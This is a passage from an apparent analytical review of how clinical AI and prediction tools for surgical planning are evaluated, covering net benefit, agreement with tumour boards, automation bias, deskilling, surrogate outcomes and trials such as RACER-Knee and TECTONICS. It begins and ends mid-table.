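| Who gets a bed | Patients with the complication | Patients without it | Net benefit |
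|---|---|---|---|
| Those flagged by the correct model | 50 | 150 | 0.024 |
| Those flagged by the faulty model | 80 | 420 | 0.006 |
| Everyone | 105 | 895 | −0.053 |
| No one | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A net benefit of 0.024 is equivalent to providing 24 necessary beds per 1,000 patients and no unnecessary ones. The calibration error reduces this net benefit by three quarters without changing the AUROC. Teams that disagree about the threshold can repeat the calculation over a range of thresholds and plot the results as a decision curve.

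Using net benefit means assuming that acting helps the patients who would have the event. Suppose surgeons refuse to operate on any of the 200 frail and fit patients whose predicted risk of death is above 30%. In the old records, the model flags 100 frail patients, of whom 40 died. The net benefit of refusing them appears to be 40/200 − (60/200) × 0.43, or 0.07, which is better than operating on everyone (0). Once the surgeons refuse such patients, 60 of 100 die, and the net benefit rises to 0.21. It rises because the formula counts each death in a flagged patient as a correct refusal, even though the refusals caused 20 extra deaths.

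This misuses the formula, but the error isn't visible in the result. Someone has to establish separately that the action works, whether it is refusing to operate, booking an intensive-care bed or prescribing physiotherapy. If an intensive-care bed prevented no harm, the benefit B would be zero and no predicted risk would be high enough to justify booking one.

The formula also applies the same trade-off to every patient. A patient who wants to attend a wedding soon would set a different threshold for the same operation than one who wants to be alive in five years. And the formula gives every false alarm the same weight, although one that takes up a hospital's last free bed matters more than one that takes up the first of 100.

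### Does agreement with a tumour board show that the advice is correct?

Some tools recommend a treatment rather than predict an outcome. Researchers usually test them by comparing their recommendations with those of a tumour board, a meeting at which surgeons, oncologists, radiologists and other specialists agree on a plan for each cancer patient. The board's plan is a judgement that can be wrong, so high agreement shows only that the tool's advice is similar to that of a particular group of doctors.

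IBM's Watson for Oncology is the best-known early example. It predates today's language models, and specialists at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York guided its development. *Artificial Intelligence in Decision-Making for Colorectal Cancer Treatment Strategy* (Aikemu, Xue and colleagues, 2021) compared its recommendations with those of the board at a Shanghai hospital for 250 patients in 2017 and early 2018. The board did not see Watson's output, and the doctors who ran Watson did not know the board's plan. Watson and the board agreed in 91% of all cases and in 93% of the 59 cases in which the plan was surgery.

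The study defined agreement generously. Watson sorted treatments into "recommended", "for consideration" and "not recommended", and the researchers counted a match if the board's plan was in either of the first two. A case could therefore count as a match even if Watson recommended a different treatment and listed the board's choice only as an alternative. During the study, the Shanghai team also reported disagreements to the supplier, which updated the software, for instance to stop it recommending chemotherapy after surgery for patients over 80. Part of the 91% agreement may therefore reflect Watson being adjusted to this board.

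Some of the disagreements arose because China had treatments that Watson did not include. In other cases, Watson's recommendations conflicted with guidelines. For example, it recommended observation alone for some high-risk stage II patients, contrary to the Chinese guideline.

Patients lived longer when Watson and the board agreed on their treatment, and Aikemu and colleagues suggest that such systems may therefore have a role in improving outcomes. The comparison cannot support that, because Watson did not influence any of the board's decisions and the study has no group of patients who received Watson's plan instead. Aikemu and colleagues also give a simpler explanation for the difference, that the patients in disputed cases were probably older and had more complicated disease.

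Another study of Watson in colorectal cancer found 66.9% agreement, according to *Artificial intelligence in colorectal cancer multidisciplinary decision-making*. Without patient outcomes, we cannot tell whether Watson gave worse advice in that study or was compared with a different kind of board.

A board and a tool will also agree more often by chance when both choose the same option for most patients. If each picks 80% of patients for surgery at random, they will agree on 68% of patients on average. Researchers correct for this with Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then divides the result by 1 minus the chance agreement. In the largest colorectal study in the same review, three language models agreed with the board in 62.5–65.4% of 1,423 cases, but their kappa values indicated only fair agreement.

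Published figures need checking here too. *Chat GPT Performance in Multi-Disciplinary Boards* reports 76.4% agreement between ChatGPT and the board for 100 patients, and a kappa of 0.764. These figures cannot both be right, because kappa corrects for agreement expected by chance. The board and ChatGPT chose surgery and preoperative treatment so often that chance alone would produce agreement in at least 31% of cases. With 76.4% agreement, kappa could be no higher than about 0.66.

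### Where the disagreements fall

An overall agreement rate can hide disagreements about whether to operate, which matter most to a surgeon. In *Concordance between GPT-4 and a multidisciplinary tumor board in pancreatic cancer*, GPT-4 agreed with the board in 33 of 45 cases (73%). It disagreed in 7 of the 19 cases where the board advised surgery, compared with 2 of the 20 where the board advised drug treatment, either before surgery or as palliative care.

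A tool that recommends surgery too often can still match nearly all of a board's decisions to operate. In *Utility of Artificial Intelligence for Decision Making in Thoracic Multidisciplinary Tumor Boards*, the board chose surgery for 26 patients, and the AI recommended it for 25 of them. But the AI also recommended surgery for 9 of the 24 patients for whom the board had chosen something else. The systematic review *The utility of large language models in oncological multidisciplinary team meetings* lists overtreatment of frail patients and occasional life-threatening recommendations among the limitations of these models.

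Much of the agreement may come from work that clinicians have already done. In the thoracic study, the AI's advice was wrong, judged against the board's decision, in 10 of 19 cases when the description omitted the cancer's stage and in 3 of 33 when it included it. For 30 patients with colorectal liver metastases in a study described in the colorectal review, agreement rose from 66.7% to 93.3% once the researchers specified whether the tumours were potentially resectable. Resectability is most of the decision for a patient considering a hemihepatectomy, and judging it takes a surgeon and a radiologist.

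A tool that disagrees with a tumour board may still be right. Another study in the review compared ChatGPT-4's plans with a board's and checked both against the German guideline. Before treatment, when the two plans differed substantially, the board's followed the guideline in 94.1% of cases. When they differed only in part, both followed it in 70% of cases. *ChatGPT concordance with guidelines and tumour board treatment recommendations in gastrointestinal cancer*, a pilot study of treatment after surgery, found that ChatGPT and the board followed guidelines about equally often overall.

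Guidelines are a more independent standard than one board, but they are written for typical patients. A plan that departs from them may be right for an 85-year-old who does not want chemotherapy.

### What happens when the board sees the advice

A few studies have let the board use the AI's output, rather than only measuring how often the two agree. The colorectal review describes a prospective study by Perez and colleagues (2026), *Real-time integration of a large language model into multidisciplinary tumour boards*, in which the AI's input led the board to refine 10.3% of final recommendations and replace 3.4%. The study covered general medical oncology, so the rates may differ for decisions about surgery.

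These percentages measure how much the AI influenced the board's plans, and they would be the same if it had led the board to replace 34 good plans with worse ones. The review gives no outcomes for the patients whose plans changed, and it concludes that current evidence is not enough to establish that AI improves boards' decisions or patients' outcomes. Its only example with clinical outcomes, the Danish colorectal programme, concerned care around the operation rather than the choice of treatment.

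Boards may change their minds more often when someone points out a disagreement. *AI-enhanced oncology MDT 2.0*, a systematic review, found only one study that reported how often this happened. Researchers took the disputed cases back to the board with the AI's output visible, and the board changed its recommendation in about half of them, or roughly 15% of all cases. All the changes concerned drug treatment after surgery for stage II colon cancer. A board might change some decisions on a second look anyway, so a fair test would also send back some cases without the AI's output.

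In *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations*, a tumor board made its decisions first and then read advice from two language models running on local computers. One model's advice matched the board's decision on whether to aim for cure or palliation in 16 of 17 cases, but matched its choice of first-line treatment in only 6. The board amended one of its 17 plans because the AI's advice drew its attention to a follow-up examination that no one had done yet. That change is easier to judge than most because the board could check the patient's record to see that the examination was missing.

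## What changes when clinicians see the tool's output?

An accurate tool does not necessarily make clinicians more accurate. They may ignore correct advice or accept wrong advice, and some advice only repeats what they already know. Researchers therefore have to measure how well clinicians and the tool perform together.

Suppose a surgeon judges correctly whether a tumour is resectable in 80% of patients, a tool does so in 90%, and their errors are independent. Both are right in 72% of patients, only the tool in 18%, only the surgeon in 8% and neither in 2%. After seeing the tool's output, the surgeon could be right in anywhere from 72% of patients, if they settled every disagreement wrongly, to 98%, if they settled every one correctly. If the tool were right about exactly the same patients as the surgeon, its advice would not change any of the surgeon's judgements.

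Real clinicians fall between these extremes. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* reports 1,300 assessments of ear images. After seeing the AI's output, doctors corrected 384 of their errors and changed 46 correct diagnoses to wrong ones. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a study of Barrett's oesophagus (a precancerous change in the gullet), examiners disregarded correct advice and reached the wrong diagnosis in 16% of cases.

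### The Periop ORACLE trial

Periop ORACLE, a randomised trial at Barnes-Jewish Hospital in St Louis, tested whether clinicians predict complications better when they can see predictions from machine-learning models. The clinicians made their predictions during operations, so the trial did not test planning, but the models mainly used facts known before surgery.

*Protocol for the perioperative outcome risk assessment with computer learning enhancement* (Fritz, King and colleagues, 2022) describes a study in which anaesthesia clinicians in a remote "control tower" read the records of patients whose operations were at an early stage. They rated each patient's risk of death within 30 days and of acute kidney injury within seven days on a five-point scale, from very low to very high. Software randomly assigned each review to be done with or without the model's output. The display gave a probability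 for each complication, such as 4.5%, and listed the features that contributed most to it.

The investigators had good reason to expect an improvement, because the models had an AUROC of 0.91 for death and 0.90 for kidney injury on the records of 16,891 earlier patients held out of training.

The results come from *Effect of machine learning models on clinician prediction of postoperative complications* (2024), an analysis of 5,071 patients and 89 clinicians. Within the follow-up periods, 98 patients died and 450 had kidney injury. The first two rows of the table show weighted kappa, a form of Cohen's kappa that gives partial credit for near misses.

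| Measure | Without the model's output | With it | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the model on death (weighted kappa) | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.13 (0.10 to 0.17) |
| Agreement with the model on kidney injury (weighted kappa) | 0.54 | 0.79 | 0.25 (0.21 to 0.29) |
| Clinicians' AUROC for death | 0.780 | 0.793 | 0.013 (−0.070 to 0.097) |
| Clinicians' AUROC for kidney injury | 0.688 | 0.734 | 0.046 (−0.003 to 0.091) |

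The clinicians' ratings moved towards the model's, but their accuracy did not improve significantly. The investigators concluded that machine-learning assistance did not improve clinicians' performance.

That conclusion is a little stronger than the intervals justify. Before the trial, the investigators set 0.07 as the smallest difference in AUROC that would matter clinically, and both intervals include it. The interval for death also includes a decrease of 0.07, because 98 deaths were too few to measure the effect precisely. For kidney injury, nearly all of the interval lies above zero, so a modest benefit is plausible.

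Still, the assisted clinicians reached an AUROC of 0.793 for death, well below the 0.91 used in the sample-size calculation. The investigators had assumed that clinicians would do about as well as the models. *Advancing Perioperative Medicine With AI* attributes the shortfall to clinicians anchoring on their own predictions. This can only be part of the explanation, since their agreement with the models rose sharply, especially for kidney injury.

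The way the trial measured accuracy may also have contributed. Kappa reflects the ratings of all patients, nearly all of whom survived, while the AUROC for death depends heavily on the ratings of the 98 who died. Clinicians could therefore agree with the model about many more survivors without getting much better at recognising the patients who would die. The five-point scale also loses detail. A clinician might rate two patients with predicted risks of 1.5% and 4.5% both as "low risk", and the AUROC would then count them as a tie. Alternatively, the models may have performed worse on new patients than on old records.

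The remote setting makes it hard to apply the result to surgeons. The control-tower clinicians worked from electronic records, which were also the models' source of data, so they had little independent information to add. A surgeon who has examined the patient knows more, and might correct the model more often or gain less from it. The trial also could not show whether the predictions would change a decision to operate, because every operation had already begun. The trial was part of a larger one, TECTONICS, which examined patient outcomes.

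### Where assistance has helped

A trial with surgeons had a better result on a question closer to the liver case. Chen, Tong, Deng and their colleagues asked 12 surgical oncologists to assess 166 past patients with colorectal liver metastases with and without a prognostic tool, leaving five weeks between assessments to limit the effect of memory. With the tool, the surgeons' AUROC for predicting death within three years was 0.091 higher, but the confidence interval ran from 0.001 to 0.181, so the true gain could be negligible. Junior and mid-level surgeons benefited most.

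The surgeons also decided faster (2.53 minutes per case instead of 3.04) and felt more confident, though added confidence is useful only if it comes in the cases they get right. Because the patients had already been treated, the trial could not show whether better predictions would lead to better surgical decisions.

In *Evaluation of the performance of radiologists assisted by AI*, six radiologists detected 78% of colorectal liver metastases on CT without AI and 79% with it. For all liver lesions, the senior radiologists' detection rate rose from 58% to 60% with AI, while the junior radiologists' fell from 65% to 62%. A hospital therefore can't assume that a tool will help its least experienced staff.

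Surgeons did benefit from AI in *Automated MRI system for clinically significant prostate cancer detection*. Nine clinicians read 250 cases, and their overall AUROC rose from 0.80 to 0.86 with AI. Urologists and general radiologists improved significantly, but senior radiologists hardly improved.

A tool's accuracy can also depend on the person using it. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* describes an experiment in which 20 operators scanned the same five patients with ultrasound. Their biopsy recommendations were correct 69.8% of the time before they saw the AI's output and 69.2% afterwards. The AI's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% depending on who did the scan. Five patients are too few for a general conclusion, but a test on images selected by experts would not have shown this variation.

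### What happens when the advice is wrong

Automation bias means giving a machine's output more weight than the evidence warrants. It is hard to study in ordinary practice because a good tool is seldom wrong, and when it is, nobody knows at the time. Researchers therefore give clinicians wrong advice on purpose or select cases that a real tool got wrong. Most participants in these studies have been radiologists.

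The best-known experiment is by Dratsch and colleagues (2023). According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a 2026 study of the effect of smaller errors, led by Filippo Pesapane of the European Institute of Oncology in Milan. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms without AI, then with AI, and finally with AI and heatmaps, which colour the parts of the image that most influenced the output. The investigators had secretly shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category. When the radiologists saw a wrong recommendation before making their own decision, they followed it in 36% of cases.

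In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. The AI gave some false alarms, such as marking a harmless variation in an artery as an aneurysm. The table compares the least and most experienced readers in the three experiments.

| Experiment | What the figures measure | Least experienced | Most experienced |
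|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms, 2023 | Correct ratings with correct advice, then with wrong advice | 80%, then 20% | 82%, then 46% |
| Mammograms, Milan | Wrong recommendations that readers followed | 42% | 30% |
| Brain scans | False-alarm cases rated normal without AI, then with it | 63%, then 23% | 63%, then 63% |

Experience helped in all three experiments, but only the most experienced brain-scan readers seemed immune to wrong advice, and that result comes from 30 readings. The error rates are much higher than a working hospital should see. In Milan, half the mammograms showed cancer and nearly a third of the advice was wrong. These experiments show that wrong advice can mislead experts, but they can't be used to estimate how often that will happen in a hospital.

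The most worrying error for the liver case is a tumour the tool fails to mark. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a July 2026 study from the University of Nottingham that used real errors made by a commercial tool. Ten readers interpreted 60 mammograms, first alone and, six weeks later, with the tool. In the 14 cases where the tool had missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% to 39%.

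Eye-tracking cameras showed that the readers searched slightly less, making 0.44 fixations per second instead of 0.47. This change seems too small to explain the whole drop, so some readers may have looked at the cancer and decided it was harmless because the tool hadn't marked it. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that the readers were experienced with mammograms but had used AI little. More practice with the tool might make them more careful or more trusting.

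In Nottingham, the tool's false alarms did not make readers less accurate. In the 14 cases where the tool marked something harmless, specificity (the share of healthy cases that readers correctly cleared) rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it. On one normal mammogram, six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area without AI, but only two did with it, even though the tool placed three marks. Those marks had low suspicion scores of 10% to 35%, which may have reassured the readers.

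A clinician can also read a scan correctly and still let the tool change the treatment. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a simulation in which residents saw wrong risk estimates alongside breast images. In 19.4% of the cases they had classified correctly, they changed the patient's management to follow the wrong estimate. A study that scored only the residents' readings would have missed these errors. Similarly, a surgeon could measure the liver remnant correctly but cancel the operation because a risk model wrongly predicts liver failure.

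There is less evidence from surgeons. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* describes a study by Leon and colleagues in which cardiac surgeons rated language models' answers to 15 complex cases. After seeing expert answers, the surgeons changed 7.6% of their ratings from favourable to unfavourable and 2.6% in the other direction, so their first ratings had more often been too generous than too strict. This suggests that surgeons can find it hard to spot plausible but wrong reasoning without an independent answer, although those in the study were grading text rather than planning operations.

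Clinicians who agree with a tool's wrong advice may have made the same mistake without it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tested this by running the AI for all the doctors but hiding its output from one group. When the AI was wrong, 57% of the doctors who saw its suggestion gave the same wrong diagnosis, as did 40% of those who did not see it. The difference of about 16 percentage points could be due to chance. *AISIM*, a study of an AI tool's user interface, found a clearer effect. Participants had 3.8 times the odds of matching the AI's answer when they used the tool, even when its top three suggestions were all wrong.

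The benefit of correct AI advice can outweigh the harm of wrong advice. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of people interpreting X-rays, accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. At those rates, the AI would lower overall accuracy only if it were wrong in more than about 74% of cases. But this calculation counts every error equally, so a tool that prevented ten harmless errors and caused one wrong liver resection would look like a clear improvement.

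### Do explanations and confidence figures help?

In the Milan experiment, automation bias fell from 36% to 18% when readers saw heatmaps, and the least experienced readers improved most. Part of the improvement could have come from the order of the rounds. Every reader used the heatmaps in the last round, when they had more practice with the tool and may have started to distrust it.

However, the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* concludes that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and can sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. A radiologist can use a heatmap to reject a diagnosis that depends on a stray artefact, but the heatmap may not draw attention to a liver tumour that the software has missed. The clinicians in Periop ORACLE also had a kind of explanation, a list of the features behind each prediction, but their accuracy did not clearly improve.

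Showing how uncertain a prediction is might help clinicians decide when to check it. Most of the clinicians the ORACLE team consulted said that confidence intervals would be overwhelming, so they were left out of the display. But *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* warns that a probability with two decimal places can look more certain than the data justify. *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* recommends adding confidence measures, but notes that finding out how they affect training would require a dedicated long-term study.

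### Is the surgeon a reliable safeguard?

Many articles on surgical AI rely on the surgeon to catch the tool's errors. For example, Congdon writes in *AI in the OR* that surgeons must remain the final decision-makers. This makes the surgeon responsible for the decision, but it does not show that the surgeon will notice when the tool is wrong. The surgical society SAGES warns in *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery* that surgeons may passively accept an incorrect recommendation.

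A hospital could badly underestimate the remaining risk if it assumes that its staff check as well with a tool as they do without one. The liver MRI tool from the Netherlands Cancer Institute missed about 23% of tumours in testing. If radiologists found 71% of those, as the Nottingham readers did without AI, the tool and the radiologists would both miss about 7% of all tumours. If they found only 39%, as the readers did with AI, both would miss about 14%. The Nottingham rates come from mammograms rather than liver scans, so these figures only illustrate how much the assumption matters.

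To check the tool's output effectively, clinicians need independent information, time, skill and the authority to disagree. The independent information can come from the original scan or from facts that were not entered into the tool, such as recent chemotherapy or a liver function test result.

Checking a tool's output takes time, and hospitals often buy these tools to save time. If software prepares a liver model in 15 minutes, nobody will spend several hours outlining the liver by hand to check it. The surgeon can still check the parts the plan depends on, such as the line between the liver's two sides, but only if the schedule allows time for it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that users defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify.

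Using the tool well includes knowing when to overrule it. In the ear study, doctors who rejected the AI's advice reached the correct diagnosis only 32% of the time. Telling clinicians to be more sceptical could therefore make them reject more good advice as well as bad. Clinicians also get few chances to practise spotting the tool's errors. If a tool makes a plan-changing error in 2% of patients, a surgeon who plans 50 operations a year will encounter about one such error a year.

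A clinician who notices an error must also be able to act on it. A junior radiologist who thinks the software has missed a tumour needs to be able to pause the plan until a senior colleague has reviewed it, without first having to prove the software wrong. Clear rules for overriding the tool can make this possible.

The Milan results suggest that clinicians get limited protection from the AI's errors by recording their own opinion before they see its output, as is commonly suggested. When the wrong recommendation appeared after the first reading, readers still abandoned a correct answer in 34% of cases, close to the 36% who followed the AI when its advice came first. Recording the first opinion is still useful for monitoring the tool's effect. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends keeping the initial decision, the AI's output and the final decision, so that a hospital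 can count how often the output leads clinicians to correct a mistake or to make one.

### Can routine use erode skill?

If clinicians lose skill by using a tool, they also become worse at checking it. The best-known evidence of such a loss comes from colonoscopy, where AI marks possible polyps on the live video. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2025 study from Poland, examined colonoscopies that experienced doctors performed without AI, before and after their centres introduced it. The share in which they found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so other changes, such as a different mix of patients, may account for part of the fall.

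A Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used AI, while they used it and after it was removed. The figures show how often they found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
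|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced endoscopists improved significantly while they had AI. After it was removed, neither group differed significantly from its starting level. But the results don't rule out a moderate loss of skill. For the experienced group, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28% to about 23%. In the inexperienced group, experience gained over roughly two years could have hidden a loss, and some endoscopists performed fewer than 30 colonoscopies in the last phase.

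Both studies may also be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI in other colonoscopies when the researchers measured their unaided performance, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once doctors no longer have the tool. Even a temporary loss would be a problem for a hospital that uses AI every day and needs its staff to cope when the software fails.

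Learning with AI may even help trainees. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that trainees who learned with AI detection scored better on quality measures in later colonoscopies than conventionally trained colleagues. The study was retrospective and covered only six endoscopists.

All this is indirect evidence about surgical planning. Endoscopists may search live video for polyps hundreds of times a year. A liver surgeon plans far fewer operations, and planning also involves judgements about anatomy, risk and the patient's wishes. Reading the scan is the part of planning most like searching for polyps. A trainee who has only ever seen livers with the vessels already labelled may never learn to trace the middle hepatic vein on an unlabelled CT, and so be unable to tell when the labels are wrong. *Artificial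 Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* proposes testing directly whether trainees have acquired a skill, by removing the guidance and seeing whether they can still perform.

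## Do patients do better when these tools are used?

Most studies of planning tools measure a surrogate outcome, such as implant alignment, in place of how patients fare. Surrogates are quicker and cheaper to study. An X-ray shows an implant's alignment within days of surgery, but a badly placed implant may take ten years to fail.

### When is a surrogate good enough?

A surrogate is reliable only if improving it also improves patients' outcomes and the tool causes no other harm that the surrogate does not reflect. It is not enough that patients with better surrogate results often do better.

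In the liver case, patients with larger remnants are less likely to have liver failure. Suppose a planning tool leads surgeons to leave larger remnants, partly by cutting closer to the tumour. Among 1,000 patients, the number with liver failure might fall from 20 to 10 while the number with cancer left at the cut edge rises from 80 to 120. The tool would still look successful in a study that measured only remnant size.

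The best evidence on surrogate outcomes comes from AI-assisted endoscopy, which is not surgical planning but has been tested in many randomised trials. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, describe a meta-analysis of 28 trials in which AI raised the share of colonoscopies that found an adenoma by about 20%. Finding more adenomas should prevent cancers, but only if the extra ones are dangerous. In a Spanish screening programme, AI helped doctors find more small growths, but the share of patients with advanced growths detected was nearly the same with AI (34.8%) as without it (34.6%). Baydili and colleagues conclude that there is still little evidence that these systems reduce deaths or cancers that appear between screenings.

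Stomach examinations show a similar pattern. In a trial at one centre, AI cut the share of tumours that doctors missed from 27.3% to 6.1%. A later trial with 29,514 participants at 24 hospitals found that AI reduced the number of areas doctors failed to inspect, an indirect measure of how well they find tumours. But doctors found tumours in 1.42% of patients when they used AI and 1.25% when they did not, a difference that could be due to chance.

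A planning tool can help a patient only if its output improves a decision, the team carries out that decision, and the resulting care is better for the patient. Three large projects have tested different parts of this sequence in surgery.

### RACER-Knee: does a more precise operation help?

RACER-Knee compared knee replacements done with a robotic arm to those done with conventional instruments. The surgeon controls the arm, which positions the cutting tools, so the trial tested how precisely surgeons carry out a plan. It did not test a model that predicts risk or recommends treatment.

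The University of Warwick's *Robotic assisted knee replacement gives the same patient outcomes as a surgeon* describes a study of 339 patients treated by 33 surgeons at 10 UK hospitals. The results appeared in *The Lancet* in August 2026. Stryker, which makes the robot, paid the extra costs of robotic surgery but had no part in the analysis.

The main outcome was the Forgotten Joint Score, which measures how far patients can forget about their artificial joint in daily life. It runs from 0 to 100, and higher is better. Vaishya (2026), in *RACER-Knee Trial*, gives these figures:

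| Measure | Robotic arm (168 patients) | Conventional instruments (171 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between planned and achieved leg alignment | 2.0° | 2.8° |
| Forgotten Joint Score at one year | 49.2 | 50.2 |
| Patients with serious adverse events | 16 | 16 |

The robot made the operation more precise, but patients did not notice a difference. After statistical adjustment, the robotic group scored 1.5 points lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 7.5 points lower to 4.5 points higher. The top of that range is well below the 12-point difference that the investigators had decided beforehand would matter to patients, so an average benefit of that size is very unlikely. Robotic operations also took 10.5 minutes longer and cost about £950 more.

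The trial deserves more weight than most surgical trials because patients did not know which operation they had. Robotic surgery leaves small extra cuts where the surgeon fixes tracking pins to the shin, so surgeons made sham cuts in the conventional group. Everyone had the same CT scan before surgery, and the team masked the operation notes. Otherwise, patients might have rated their knees higher because they knew a robot had been involved.

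Edward Davis, one of the two chief investigators, explains the result by saying that surgeons need to understand better what the ideal position for a knee replacement is and how to adapt it to each patient. Placing the implant more precisely does little good if the planned position is wrong.

A simple calculation shows how large this effect could be. Let t be the distance in degrees between the planned alignment and the best alignment for the patient, and let e be the typical error in carrying out the plan. If the errors are random and unrelated to the plan, the typical distance from the best alignment is

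√(t² + e²)

Suppose the typical errors in carrying out the plan are 2.8° with conventional instruments and 2.0° with the robot. If the plan is perfect (t = 0), the robot reduces the distance from the best alignment by 29%. If the plan is 4° off (t = 4°), the robot reduces that distance from 4.9° to 4.5°, about 8%. Nobody knows the real value of t, but the calculation shows why precision helps more when the plan is good.

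Another possible explanation is that an improvement of 0.8° is too small for patients to feel, even if the plan is right. Vaishya suggests the robot might help mainly by preventing a few badly aligned knees. If it did so for 5% of patients and each gained 20 points, the average score would rise by only 1 point, which the trial could not have detected. Alignment may also matter more for how long the implant lasts than for how it feels after a year. The investigators will follow the patients for ten years to find out.

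Serious adverse events affected about 9.5% of patients in both the robotic and conventional surgery groups, but with so few patients, the true rates could plausibly differ by about six percentage points in either direction. The University of Warwick therefore goes a little too far when it says the robotic procedure is as safe as conventional surgery.

### Why records and trials of the same robot can disagree

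Before RACER-Knee, much of the evidence for robotic knee surgery came from hospital records. HealthDay's *The Pros & Cons of Robotic Knee Replacement Surgery* (2024) describes a comparison of more than 17,000 robotic operations with more than 540,000 conventional ones. Patients in the robotic group had an 88% lower risk of a dislocated implant and a 53% lower risk of pneumonia.

The pneumonia result is a reason to doubt the other results. It is hard to see how a more accurate bone cut could halve the risk of a lung infection. More likely, hospitals with robots treated healthier patients or gave better care in other ways. Those differences could also explain part of the apparent benefit to the joint.

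Other records were less favourable. HealthDay's *AAOS* (2024) reports on 9,220 patients in the American joint registry, all aged 65 or over, whose surgeons fixed the implants without cement. Within two years, 1.16% of the robotic group and 1.30% of the conventional group needed another operation on the joint. Robotic surgery at first seemed to carry a higher risk of repeat surgery for infection or loosening, but the difference was no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for age, sex and other illnesses.

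Randomised trials do not all agree either. Bollars, Nathwani and colleagues, in *Imageless handheld robotic-assisted total knee arthroplasty showed better clinical outcomes*, report better preliminary results at one year with a different, handheld robot. RACER-Knee tested only one robot and one implant system, so it cannot rule out a benefit from another device.

### TECTONICS: does advice from a remote team help?

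TECTONICS, the larger trial that included Periop ORACLE, tested advice given during the operation, so it is indirect evidence about planning. Between July 2019 and January 2023, staff in the control tower rated risks, watched for warning signs and sent recommendations to colleagues in the operating room. Each day, the investigators randomly assigned every operating room to this support or usual care.

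King, Fritz and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of telemedicine support for intraoperative anaesthesia care on postoperative outcomes*, report the results for 71,927 patients:

| Outcome | With support | Usual care | Relative risk (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death within 30 days | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.01 (0.87 to 1.16) |
| Respiratory failure | 3.2% | 3.2% | 0.98 (0.88 to 1.09) |
| Acute kidney injury | 7.0% | 7.1% | 0.99 (0.92 to 1.06) |
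| Delirium in intensive care | 32.6% | 32.1% | 1.02 (0.94 to 1.10) |

A relative risk of 1 means no difference. The interval for kidney injury makes a reduction of more than 8% unlikely. Decision support could still have prevented up to about 13% of deaths, or caused up to 16% more.

Machine learning had a limited role. A screen in the control tower showed each patient's predicted risk of several complications. Staff could use it when choosing whose anaesthetic plan to review, but they were free to choose other patients. The alerts came from separate software that monitored live data such as blood pressure. The trial had no group that received the same support without the predictions, so its result does not show whether the predictions were useful. Periop ORACLE tested this more directly and found no clear improvement in clinicians' accuracy.

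The control tower reviewed only 11,812 of the 35,302 cases in the supported group and delivered alerts for 2,044 patients, or 5.8% of the group. If the alerted patients had a 5% risk of death and the alerts prevented one death in five, about 20 lives would be saved, but mortality in the whole group would fall only from 1.80% to 1.74%. The trial could not have detected such a small difference, even with nearly 72,000 patients.

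The advice could also help only if staff followed it. In a sample of cases in which the tower contacted the operating room, they followed about half of the recommendations. Many clinicians worked in both supported and unsupported rooms, so they may have applied what they learned from the tower to patients in the comparison group, which would make the difference between the groups smaller.

Despite these problems, a hospital that introduced the same service should not expect fewer complications, because the trial compared it with usual care under normal working conditions and the result was negative. The result might be different if patients were chosen in a better way, or if the advice came before the operation, when there is more time to act on it.

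### The Danish programme: is it the model or the extra care?

The Danish colorectal programme comes closest to testing a planning tool in use. A model predicts each patient's risk, which determines which of four bundles of care the patient receives. Patients at higher risk receive more intensive care. Severe complications were less common in the programme than under standard care (19.1% against 28.0%).

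*Artificial intelligence in colorectal cancer multidisciplinary decision-making* also reports that medical complications fell from 37.3% to 23.7% and that fewer patients had to return to hospital. Ismail Gögenur, one of the researchers, told the University of Copenhagen that the programme could free up about 18,000 Danish kroner per patient.

These outcomes matter to patients in themselves, so they are not surrogates. But a before-and-after comparison makes it hard to tell what caused the improvement, because surgical technique, staffing or the mix of patients could also have changed. The programme included only 194 patients, so the true rate of severe complications could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 25%.

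Even if the programme caused the whole improvement, the model may have contributed little. In an invented example, 280 of 1,000 patients would have a severe complication under standard care, and the extra care prevents one third of the complications among patients who receive it. Surgeons can identify 60% of the patients who would have a complication, and the model can identify 75%.

| Who receives the extra care | Complications prevented | Patients with a severe complication |
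|---|---|---|
| No one | 0 | 28.0% |
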